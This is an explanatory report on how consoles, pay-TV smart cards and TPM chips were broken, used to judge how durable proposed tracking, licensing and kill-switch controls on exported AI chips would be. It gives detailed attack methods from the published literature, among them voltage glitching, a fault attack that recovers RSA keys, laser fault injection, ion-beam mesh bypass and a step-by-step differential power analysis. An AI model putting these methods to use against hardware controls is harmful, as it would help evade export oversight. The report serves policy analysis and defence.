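# What the hacking of consoles, copy protection and smart cards shows about how long controls on AI chips would last

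## What are hardware controls on a device its owner wants to defeat?

A hardware control is a function built into a device that limits what the person holding it can do with it. A game console runs only software that its maker has approved. A pay-TV card unscrambles only the channels that the viewer has paid for, and some printers reject cartridges made by other firms. Companies have sold devices with such controls for about thirty years, to customers who often had good reason to want the controls removed.

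The same idea now appears in AI policy. Developers train and run large AI systems on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer of these is the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China since October 2022. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that exporters and officials have no reliable way to tell who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. CNAS wants chips to carry hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip)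 that report on or limit the chip's use. Nobody knows how long such a mechanism would withstand a determined owner, and most of the evidence comes from consoles, smart cards and printers.

### The owner as the attacker

Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders. A laptop's owner wants the password prompt to work, installs updates, and calls the police if the laptop is stolen. When a hardware control restricts what the owner can do, the owner is the attacker. He already has the device, can buy more, and can work on them without being interrupted.

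Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, described this reversal in general terms. They wrote about smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small processor and memory but no screen, keyboard or network link of their own. An ordinary computer's parts all serve one party, but a smart card relies on the keyboard and screen of somebody else's terminal, its issuer controls the software, and another party owns the data. They argued that each of these "splits" makes new attacks possible. A full system may have six parties with different interests, but the split that matters for hardware controls is between the cardholder and the data owner. For example, a customer holds a prepaid phone card but the phone company owns the balance stored on it, and a customer who can rewrite that balance can give himself credit he hasn't paid for.

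The card must protect its contents with very little control over its surroundings, and even its electricity comes from outside. The cardholder has the card "on his own terms" and can take it to a laboratory, run any experiment he likes, and destroy as many cards as it takes to learn how they work. A thief is worse off because the rightful holder will soon notice that the card is gone. By 1999, Schneier and Shostack could already cite successful attacks on pay-TV cards and on the cards in digital mobile phones.

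Schneier and Shostack had little confidence in tougher cards and preferred to remove the split between the person who holds the card and the party that owns the data on it. A phone company can keep the balance on its own computers and issue a card that holds only an account number. The customer then has nothing on the card worth altering, though people may still guess or steal numbers. This remedy is only partly available for exported AI chips. The operator of a foreign data centre is in the cardholder's position and the US government is roughly in the data owner's, and the control exists because their interests may differ. An American company could merge the roles to some extent by keeping the chips and renting out their use. If it sells the chips outright, the buyer owns them along with the servers, the building and the network cable. Schneier and Shostack noted the same weakness in pay-TV,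 where the set-top box sits in the viewer's home along with the card, so he can easily attack both.

### Keys, signatures and start-up

Nearly every control depends on a key, a long number that somebody keeps secret. The chip on a bank card holds one, and the bank accepts a payment because only a card with that number could have computed the right reply to the bank's challenge. To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A phone checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs a system update.

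If a device only checks signatures, it needs only the public key, and its owner gains nothing by reading that key out. But a device that must decrypt something or prove its identity has to contain a secret, and an owner who extracts that secret can often do without the device.

Secure boot extends the signature check to the whole start-up, with each stage of software checking the signature of the next before running it. The iPhone's hardware, for example, accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and CNAS cites it as evidence that hardware-enabled mechanisms can be reliable. The iPhone is a rather favourable example, because secure boot also deters theft and most owners are glad of it.

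The chain of checks starts in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs when someone turns on a console. The factory fixes this code in the silicon, so a mistake in it stays for the life of the unit. The boot ROM is usually part of the device's root of trust, the part that everything else relies on and that nothing else checks. An attacker who compromises the root of trust can therefore get past the later checks that depend on it.

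Attestation lets a distant party benefit from these controls. The chip uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. Many video games use the trusted platform module, a security component in the player's PC, to keep out cheats. The game company's server can request a signed record of what the PC has loaded and refuse the PC if the record is wrong. These statements can be trusted only while the key stays secret, because an owner who extracts it can sign any statement they like.

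To stop the owner, manufacturers protect the hardware physically. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it, like a medicine bottle with a seal under the cap. Tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets or disables itself, as a shop's card terminal does when someone prises the case apart. Evidence of tampering is useless against a console owner at home because nobody will inspect the console, though an inspector might check hardware in a data centre. Tamper response is hard to make reliable, and Schneier and Shostack asked in 1999 how a card could be guaranteed to finish erasing its memory when the attacker controls the power supply.

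### After a break

Security engineers use the term "class break" for an attack that works on every unit of a design at little further cost once it has been found. A burglar who picks a lock gets into only one house, but if he finds that the same bent wire opens every lock of a popular model, he has a class break. The expense of finding one hardly matters, because the attacker can spread it over every unit.

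A defender can recover from a break through revocation or renewability. Revocation means refusing service to a key or device known to be compromised, as a bank does when it cancels a stolen card. It works only if the device, or whatever the device connects to, checks the list of cancelled keys, and it works poorly against a class break, where honest customers' units have the same flaw as the pirates'. Renewability is the ability to replace keys, code or hardware after a break, as when a bank posts a new card or a phone maker sends out an update. How much of a system the defender can replace depends on decisions made before the first unit ships, and no update can fix a flaw in a boot ROM.

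### What counts as broken

Schneier (1999) wrote in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning without answers to questions such as "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A useful measure for the second question is survival time, the time from a product's release to the first public break that defeats its purpose.

The last few words of that definition are the hardest to pin down. A console is "broken" in one sense when a hobbyist gets his own program to run on it, but copied games may still not work. When copies do work, the maker has a commercial problem, but perhaps only with customers who can solder. For a disc player, the serious event may be a leak of keys, which lets anyone write software that unlocks the films without the player. A pay-TV operator may lose very little until somebody sells a cheap pirate card that viewers can use without understanding how it works. These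 events can be years apart, so two people can correctly give quite different survival times for the same product.

None of the milestones applies neatly to AI chips. If a researcher in a laboratory makes one GPU misreport its location, the control has a weakness but may still catch nearly all smuggling. On the other hand, a buyer with thousands of smuggled GPUs doesn't need a cheap product for defeating the control to be on the open market, because employing one competent team is enough.

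Survival time can also overstate a design's strength. It counts only public breaks, which hobbyists publish because they want the credit. A smuggler or an intelligence service that found a way round a control would keep quiet, so the control's effective life could be much shorter than the public record suggests. A product can also survive for a long time because no skilled person has tried to break it.

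### The proposals for AI chips

The mildest proposal is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Light in glass fibre covers roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within one millisecond means a round trip of at most about 200 kilometres and puts the chip within about 100 kilometres. A quick reply can show that a chip is near Singapore and so not in China. A slow one proves little, because detours and congestion also add delay. The chip has to sign its reply, or some other machine near the server could answer in its place. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the idea by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the precision at about 50 miles and claims that existing chips need only a software update.

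A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese firm can rent GPUs in another country over the internet. The US Commerce Department addresses this in a separate rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Other proposals would restrict what the chip does. Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, a chip needs an active licence to operate and deducts each operation from it. When the licence is used up, the chip slows down or turns off. Prepaid electricity meters work the same way. Licensing would also help with renewability, because an owner who needs a new licence can be required to install the latest security update with it. CNAS also lists a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would let a customer run ordinary workloads but not assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

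An off-switch, or kill switch, in the strict sense is a command from outside that disables the chip. A lapsed licence has much the same effect without any command. An attacker can block a command by unplugging the network cable, but that doesn't stop the licence from expiring.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). CNAS cites a precedent for this worry, the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device with a built-in back door for officials and severe security weaknesses. CNAS thinks better designs can avoid this problem, but it concedes that companies do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. That concession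 matters more for how long the controls would last, because a data centre's owner would be such an attacker.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has so far pursued only the mildest of these controls. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need ten more full-time employees and about $12 million through 2031 for the extra work, which is a small staff for monitoring a worldwide market.

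*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the bill's wording as of June 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that go abroad, one that allows reliable verification of whether anybody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be technical. Pings to the chip qualify, but so do periodic on-site audits and attestations (in the ordinary legal sense) by a US-headquartered company that keeps the chips under its own continuous control.

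The June text of the Act does not outlaw kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. Nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or, for location checks, any physical change to the hardware, but the text does not prohibit these features and leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The Secretary would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, then annually for three more, and estimate each time what it would cost to tamper with them at scale.

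The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it, with minimal changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Nvidia has begun to track some chips itself through Fleet Intelligence, which it presents as a monitoring service for data centres. The operator installs an agent, a small background program whose source code is public, which sends temperatures, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. On the two newest generations of GPU, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also performs attestation, daily or on demand. The agent collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates on the device that go back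 to Nvidia's root of trust, and an Nvidia server compares them with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail. The older Hopper chips get only the monitoring. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration intact, but not where it is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a location estimate based on telemetry and network delay.

When Fleet Intelligence came out, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it and Nvidia could not use it to disable anything. The first objection is now somewhat weaker, because on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to run the software, so that they can show Commerce Department auditors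 which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia named no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

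The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant, as Infobae reported from an account in *MIT Technology Review*. These claims can both be true, because the estimate covers all smuggling and Nvidia was describing only the discovered cases.

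The Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked, but it would not let officials turn off a chip they learned had been smuggled. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A smuggled chip would then be of little use until somebody broke the control. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the current bill's tracking requirements, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had dismissed those requirements as untested and possibly unworkable.

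## How do attackers open a chip or make it misbehave?

An attacker can work on a chip from outside, through its pins and power supply, or open the package and work on the circuit itself. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) classes probing the chip's surface as an invasive attack, which takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the packaging. A non-invasive attack leaves the card unharmed, and an attacker who has prepared one for a particular processor and software version can usually repeat it on another card within seconds.

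Class breaks therefore tend to come from non-invasive attacks, but invasive work often comes first. Kömmerling and Kuhn had repeatedly seen pay-TV pirates open a few cards to learn how the cards worked, then use that knowledge to design a cheap attack that needed no laboratory.

In 1991 Abraham, Dolan and colleagues at IBM sorted attackers into three classes. "Clever outsiders" (class I) are intelligent but may know little about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and usually look for an existing weakness rather than try to create one. "Knowledgeable insiders" (class II) have specialised training, may have access to most of the system, and often have very good instruments. "Funded organisations" (class III) can assemble teams of specialists, use the most advanced tools, and recruit insiders. Anderson and Kuhn adopted these classes in *Tamper Resistance* (1996) but showed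 how easily people move between them. Several hundred professionally equipped chip laboratories existed worldwide, some in universities, and students had gained access to them through course projects.

### On the circuit board

A chip sits on a printed circuit board, where copper tracks connect it to memory, power and other chips. An attacker can clip a recording instrument to a track and read the data passing along it, or cut the track and feed in different data. This takes some knowledge of electronics and basic workbench equipment. If a secret crosses the board unencrypted and is the same in every unit, the attacker has to read it only once.

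Attacks on circuit boards cost far less than attacks on silicon. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's review of more than fifty board attacks, *SoK*, gives two reasons. First, the features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, so attackers can use a soldering iron and a low-power microscope instead of machines that are expensive to buy and run. Second, a board is much easier to understand, because it has tens to thousands of components, many with published manuals, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors and no public diagram. Finding the track that carries the signal they want is therefore much easier than finding the right few transistors.

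Designers respond by keeping secrets inside the chips and encrypting everything that crosses the board. Dallas Semiconductor's DS5002FP, a security processor used in payment terminals and pay-TV systems, did this in the 1990s. It kept its program encrypted in an ordinary memory chip beside it. A European signals agency had described the product series as the most secure processors on general sale, but Kuhn broke the DS5002FP in less than three months in a student laboratory, with a personal computer and about $300 of extra parts.

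Kuhn read out the chip's memory without opening it or having to find a weakness in the mathematics of its cipher. The processor encrypted its program one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values. He replaced the encrypted instructions on their way into the processor with guesses, and watched its output pins for an effect he recognised. An instruction of two unknown bytes has 65,536 possible encryptions, and his equipment tried more than 300 a second, so a full search took under four minutes. Each success gave him part of the encryption table and made the next search quicker. Eventually he could write a short program, encrypted so that the chip would run it, that sent out the contents of its memory. Anderson and Kuhn rated this as the work of a clever outsider.

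The DS5002FP encrypted its traffic but did not check that incoming instructions were genuine. Harrison and colleagues recommend that chips do both. If a chip does both correctly, an attacker with access to the circuit board sees only scrambled data and can't alter it undetected. The attacker must then either attack the silicon itself or make the chip malfunction.

### Glitches

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. In each step, electrical signals travel through the circuit and must settle before the chip stores the result. If a clock pulse comes too early or the supply voltage dips briefly, some parts of the circuit store a wrong value, and the processor skips an instruction or carries out a different one. Attackers call this a glitch. A brief pulse on the reset line can have a similar effect. The glitch doesn't destroy the chip, which keeps running its program.

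Corrupting a single instruction can expose a chip's keys or bypass its security checks. Anderson and Kuhn described a routine that sends out an answer of fixed length, counting down as it goes. If a glitch disrupts the countdown, the chip keeps transmitting and may send out the rest of its memory, including its keys. Kömmerling and Kuhn pointed to the instruction that acts on the result of a password or signature check. An attacker who disrupts that instruction doesn't have to break the cryptography. Kömmerling and Kuhn found glitching the most useful in practice of the many ways to induce faults.

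Anderson and Kuhn (1997), in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, explained how a glitch could also expose a signing key, using mathematics from Boneh and others that Lenstra had refined. In the RSA signature scheme, the public key includes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, *r* and *s*. To save time, a chip may calculate a signature separately for *r* and for *s* and then combine the halves. If a glitch spoils only the *s* half, the attacker can raise the faulty signature *S* to the public exponent *e* and subtract the message *M*. The result, *S*ᵉ − *M*, is divisible by *r* but not by *s*, so its greatest common divisor with *n* is *r*. Dividing *n* by *r* gives *s*, and the two primes give the attacker the private key. One faulty signature is enough, and the timing need not be exact because the card spends most of its time on these two calculations. The attack matters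 for attestation, which depends on a key of this sort. A chip can protect itself by checking each signature before releasing it.

The equipment is cheap, and in 1997 amateurs could build it at home. Anderson and Kuhn thought the pay-TV hacking community had invented the technique. Finding the right moment and kind of disturbance takes longer than building the equipment, but it is mostly patient searching.

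Suppose a console checks the signature on its software once, at a fixed moment after start-up. A glitch at that moment gets past the check with probability *p* = 1/50, and each attempt, including the restart, takes *t* = 2 seconds. The attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time is *t*/*p*, or 100 seconds.

The manufacturer now adds a random delay before the check, so the check can fall at any of 100 moments. The attacker has to guess which one, so *p* drops to 1/5,000 and the expected time rises to 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours. If the console also runs the check twice, with a fresh random delay each time, both glitches must succeed in the same attempt. Then *p* is 1/5,000 × 1/5,000, or one in 25 million, and the expected time is 50 million seconds, about 19 months.

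Whether this is enough depends on what the attacker wants. A modchip, a small circuit that defeats a console's checks, may have to repeat its glitch every time the player turns the console on, so even a three-hour wait would make it useless. Harrison and colleagues credit random delays, redundant checks and better filtering of the reset line with ending the reset glitch on the last version of the Xbox 360. An attacker who wants to extract a secret needs to succeed only once and can work on many units in parallel. With 100 units, the 19 months would shrink to about six days. A data centre has plenty of units, but this helps only if the secret from any one of them will do.

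The attacker may also be able to get rid of the randomness. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned that fluctuations in a chip's current can reveal which instructions it is executing, so he can wait for the check and then attack. The same fluctuations can leak keys directly, through power analysis. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended making the internal clock irregular, so that nobody outside the chip could predict when any instruction would run. In their design, a card that had received 1,000 clock pulses would almost certainly have used between 200 and 300 of them.

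The more obvious defence is to give a chip sensors that watch its voltage and clock and reset it when they go out of range. But dirty contacts and unsteady power supplies can also set off these sensors when honest customers use the chip. Anderson and Kuhn described a family of smart-card processors with a detector for slow clocks, which gave so many false alarms at power-up that the card's operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few did. Other detectors missed very brief disturbances, and Kömmerling and Kuhn found a clock sensor that worked perfectly at normal voltage but missed a clock glitch if the supply voltage fluctuated at the same moment.

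### Light and electromagnetic pulses

Voltage and clock glitches disturb the whole chip at once, but light can disturb a single transistor. Light frees electric charge in silicon, which makes a transistor conduct when it should be off. Skorobogatov and Anderson showed in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002) that an ordinary camera flash was enough to do this. They removed the package from a common microcontroller, taped a second-hand flashgun to a microscope, and narrowed the beam with aluminium foil. They could then set any chosen bit of the chip's working memory to 0 or 1.

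The flashgun cost $30, but the full setup cost more because the microscope was part of a laboratory probing station. The target was a general-purpose chip rather than a hardened smart card. Still, the attack needed far less than a full chip laboratory. Skorobogatov and Anderson called it "semi-invasive" because the attacker opens the package but leaves the chip's glass-like protective layer in place and touches no wires. They expected that a laser and a motorised stage would let an attacker hit any transistor at any chosen clock cycle.

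An attacker using this method has to open every unit, although he doesn't have to work out the method again. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held close to the chip can be more convenient because it may work through the package. The pulse acts on a small area, so a glitch detector elsewhere on the chip may not register it.

Skorobogatov and Anderson held back their announcement until they had a defence. Ordinary circuits represent a 0 or a 1 by a low or high voltage on one wire. Their defence, a "dual-rail" design, uses two wires for each bit, low-high for 0 and high-low for 1. If both wires go high, this triggers an alarm and the chip locks. An attacker who forces one transistor on is then likely to set off the alarm instead of changing the bit. Manufacturers can't add this defence to chips they have already sold, because it requires a different circuit. A metal shield over the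 chip is simpler, but infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker can shine it through the back of the chip.

### Opening and mapping the chip

Removing a chip's package, or decapping, can be cheap and simple. Anderson and Kuhn dissolved the resin around a smart-card chip with acid and rinsed it away without breaking the chip. They bought everything they needed in a pharmacy for $30. The work needed only school chemistry, though the acid is dangerous. Undergraduates on an amateur smart-card mailing list reported doing the same.

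The attacker then photographs the chip through a microscope, strips off a layer, and photographs the next. He joins the pictures into a map and uses it to find the memory, the processor and the wires between them. With the help of partly automatic image processing, Kömmerling and Kuhn could reverse engineer significant portions of a smart-card processor within a few days. In some chips they could read the permanent memory directly from the photographs, bit by bit. That memory seldom holds keys, but it holds the software that protects them, and reading this software helps the attacker plan a glitch.

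Attackers have to map a chip design only once. The work destroys a few samples, which they can usually buy. A Cambridge laboratory reverse engineered Intel's 80386, a personal computer processor with roughly 275,000 transistors, in two weeks. It typically used about six specimens of a chip to get the design right. Modern chips have many more layers and details too small to see with visible light, so mapping them takes electron microscopes and much more time.

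### Needles and ion beams

Once attackers have a map of the chip, they can read data directly from its wires. A microprobing station lowers needles with tips less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across onto individual wires. Attackers usually target the bus, the shared set of wires over which the processor reads its memory, because the data there may be unencrypted. They often damage the processor slightly first, so that it can no longer jump to other parts of its program. It then reads through its memory from beginning to end while the attackers record all the data through the needles.

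In 1999 a complete probing station cost from tens of thousands of dollars to over $100,000, and a laser cutter to open holes for the needles cost about the same. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could assemble the equipment second-hand for under $10,000. The attacker also needs steady hands and an understanding of chip design.

An attacker can also rewire the chip with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that fires a fine stream of charged atoms to cut a wire, drill down to a buried layer, or deposit metal to make a new connection. Chip companies use it to repair prototypes. Anderson and Kuhn put the price at several million dollars in 1996, and Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at less than half a million in 1999. Pirates could get around the price by renting time on a machine, which cost a few hundred dollars an hour in 1999. If each chip holds its own secret, an attacker has to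 repeat the probing or rewiring on every chip whose secret he wants.

Some manufacturers cover the chip with a sensor mesh, a layer of fine wires that raises an alarm if anyone cuts them. Kömmerling and Kuhn considered meshes one of the more effective annoyances for attackers, but listed mistakes they had found in products on sale. On one chip, the designers had extended the data bus beyond the edge of the mesh, where anyone could reach it. The worst mistake, a more general one, was to have a broken mesh only set a warning flag and to rely on the card's software to erase the secrets. Attackers had commonly disabled that software by then. Even a good mesh has gaps wider than an ion beam, so a skilled operator can use the beam to drill between the wires, or cut a window in the mesh and reconnect the loose ends around it.

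Kömmerling and Kuhn saw "no really effective short-term protection" for smart cards against careful work with an ion beam. A card has no battery, so an attacker can disable the circuit that erases its data before turning on the power. Larger devices can carry a battery, and Kömmerling and Kuhn regarded erasure as highly effective in those devices. Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* that IBM's 4758, a cryptographic processor of this type, was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the US government's highest level of tamper resistance.

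Cutting battery power to a memory doesn't reliably erase the keys in it, because the memory can keep its contents for a while afterwards. Anderson and Kuhn examined a bank's security module from the late 1980s that cut the power to its key memory when anyone opened the lid. When they turned the module back on, the master keys were almost intact, with perhaps 5 to 10% of the bits wrong. A designer therefore has to make the device overwrite its keys quickly when someone opens it.

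### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small chip-analysis firm, showed how he had broken a security chip made by Infineon. Chips of this family served as trusted platform modules in PCs and as licence chips for the Xbox 360. His slides, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010), list the steps in order: removing the package, examining the chip, photographing its layers, and studying any obstacles.

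The main obstacle was a mesh of circuits that would disable the chip if anyone broke one. Tarnovsky traced the circuits and used an ion beam to bridge them, so that he could punch tiny holes without interrupting any. He then placed a needle on the data bus inside the processor core, where instructions have to run unencrypted. He avoided further traps in the chip's software and read all the stored data, including the keys, from the bus.

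Press reports disagree about how much time and money Tarnovsky's attack took. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) gives six months of work and an estimate of $200,000 for doing the reverse engineering commercially. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine months, with microscope time at $350 an hour. IEEE Spectrum's *cracking security codes* gives $200,000 as the price of the laboratory equipment alone. Tarnovsky told Wilson the work took so long mainly because he was learning how to do it, which suggests a second design would have gone faster.

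He said he could now open and read another chip of the same type in six or seven hours, which at $350 an hour is at most about $2,450 a chip. Extracting separate secrets from 10,000 chips would take 60,000 to 70,000 hours and cost up to $25 million, so giving each chip its own key raises an attacker's costs a great deal. But an attacker needs to open only one chip if they all share a secret, and one may also be enough if each has its own secret but the server they connect to doesn't detect the same identity being used in a thousand places.

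Infineon's vice president Joerg Borchert defended the company by telling Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, that "you are just attacking one computer". The attack's small scale was a reasonable defence for a stolen laptop, but less so for the Xbox, where Tarnovsky said the attack could let other companies make accessories without paying Microsoft for a licence. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standards for these modules, replied that it had never claimed to stop a physical attacker with enough time, equipment, skill and money.

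Infineon also said the chip was obsolete. Its newer chips encrypted data on the internal bus, so a needle there would supposedly pick up nothing useful, according to a blog post, *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010). Few devices had the newer chips yet. Bus encryption blocks the kind of eavesdropping Tarnovsky did, but Skorobogatov and Anderson had already noted in 2002 that an attacker could get around it by targeting the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on.

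### A recent chip with built-in defences

The RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that the British company Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, is a useful test of how far the defences have come. It has secure boot, glitch detectors, and a co-processor that helps software make redundant checks. Raspberry Pi hid a secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could read it out. It also hired a security firm, Hextree, to try. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025) explains that the company wanted to find weaknesses before customers relied on the chip.

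The contest closed at the end of December 2024, less than five months after the launch, and had four prizewinners. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks. One contestant disturbed the power supply while the chip was loading its security settings. Another attack forced the chip to start from an address the attacker chose, and a third used a laser to get past the signature check. A fourth glitched two instructions in the same run, a coincidence that repeated checks should make very rare. The fifth used an ion beam to read the memory cells.

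None of these attacks was easy. Muench, who won with a voltage glitch, called his a multi-month project with many dead ends, according to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*. But a few skilled people competing for modest prize money beat defences that Kömmerling and Kuhn could only recommend in 1999. Revised versions of the chip now block the four fault attacks, but the units already sold remain vulnerable.

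### Funded organisations

Academics and hobbyists did nearly all the work described so far. Anderson and Kuhn also looked at how governments protect devices from other governments, and found that they put little faith in tamper resistance alone. A senior official of a military agency who read their 1996 draft confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The following year, Anderson and Kuhn proposed measuring tamper resistance by the time and money an attack takes.

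"Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" cites only two known packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access, both from arms control. One, a missile sensor for the SALT II treaty, never went into use. The other, which did, was a seismic sensor for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban, so it had to sit on the territory of a government that might want it to give false readings. Engineers put it in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete so that the seismometers would detect any attempt to dig them out, and inspectors still made random visits.

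## What is differential power analysis, and how did smart-card makers respond?

In June 1998 Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, announced by email that his company, Cryptography Research, could extract secret keys from smart cards by measuring the cards' power use (Kocher 1998). The company had tried this on many cards, and all of them were vulnerable. Kocher did not believe that any card on the market was immune. Cryptography Research had already spent a year and a half working on the problem with card makers, according to the website of Rambus, which later bought the company.

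The most powerful of these techniques is differential power analysis (DPA), which recovers a key by statistically analyzing many recordings of a chip's power consumption. DPA exploits a side channel, meaning information that leaks through power use, timing or radiation rather than through the chip's intended outputs. The card's tamper sensors have nothing to detect, because the card runs normally at its usual voltage and the attacker doesn't need to drill through a mesh or disturb the clock.

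### Why power use depends on data

A transistor draws a little current when it switches, and how many transistors switch depends partly on the data the chip is handling. To measure the current, an attacker puts a small resistor in the card's power line and records the voltage across it. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) noted that a suitable recording device cost less than $400. One recording, or trace, may contain thousands of measurements taken during a single encryption.

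Sometimes an attacker can read the key from a single trace. A chip that uses RSA raises a number to a secret power, which is the key, and a simple program works through the key one bit at a time. It squares for every bit and also multiplies when the bit is 1. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) includes a trace in which the multiplications show up as taller bumps than the squarings, so a short bump followed by a tall one is a 1 and a short bump alone is a 0. Programmers can usually stop this "simple" power analysis by making the chip carry out the same steps whatever the key is. DPA is much harder to defend against (*Power Side Channels in Security ICs*, a 2016 survey of countermeasures).

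DPA detects differences in power use that are far too small to see in one trace. In an experiment from the 2011 paper, Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card encrypting 4,000 random messages with AES, the standard modern cipher. At the moment the card calculated one particular byte, the power reading averaged 116.9 units when the byte's last bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings typically strayed about 10 units from their average, so the bit could hardly be guessed from a single reading. But with about 2,000 readings in each group, the random error in the difference between the averages was only about 0.3 units, which made the 5-unit gap unmistakable.

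### Guessing the key one byte at a time

In that experiment the researchers knew the key, so they could sort the traces correctly. An attacker who doesn't know the key can guess part of it and see whether the sorting works.

An AES-128 key has 16 bytes. The cipher first combines each byte of the message, *X*, with the matching byte of the key, *K*, using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It then looks the result up in a fixed public table, *S*, to get an intermediate byte *I* = *S*[*X* ⊕ *K*]. The attacker knows *X* and *S*, so the only unknown is *K*, which has just 256 possible values.

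The attacker records a few thousand encryptions of different messages and keeps each message with its trace. He then guesses a value for the first key byte, say 106, and calculates the last bit of *I* for every message. If the first byte of a message is 0, a guess of 106 gives *I* = 2, whose last bit is 0. A guess of 103 gives *I* = 133, whose last bit is 1. He puts the traces with a predicted 1 in one pile and those with a predicted 0 in the other, averages each pile, and subtracts one average from the other at every moment *j*:

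Δ[*j*] = (average of *T*[*j*] where the predicted bit is 1) − (average of *T*[*j*] where it is 0)

*T*[*j*] is the power reading at moment *j*. If the guess is wrong, the predicted bits have little relation to what the card computed, so the attacker has in effect split the traces into two random piles. Their averages are nearly equal, and Δ stays close to zero. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moment the card handles that bit, and Δ shows a sharp peak there. The attacker tries all 256 guesses and keeps the one with the highest peak. In the 2011 experiment that guess was 103, the correct value. He doesn't have to know in advance when the card handles the byte, because he can read the timing from the position of the peak.

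He then repeats the analysis for the other 15 bytes, using the same traces, for a total of 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without power measurements he could test only complete keys, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Lengthening the key wouldn't help much, because doubling it to 32 bytes would square the number of possible keys but only roughly double his work.

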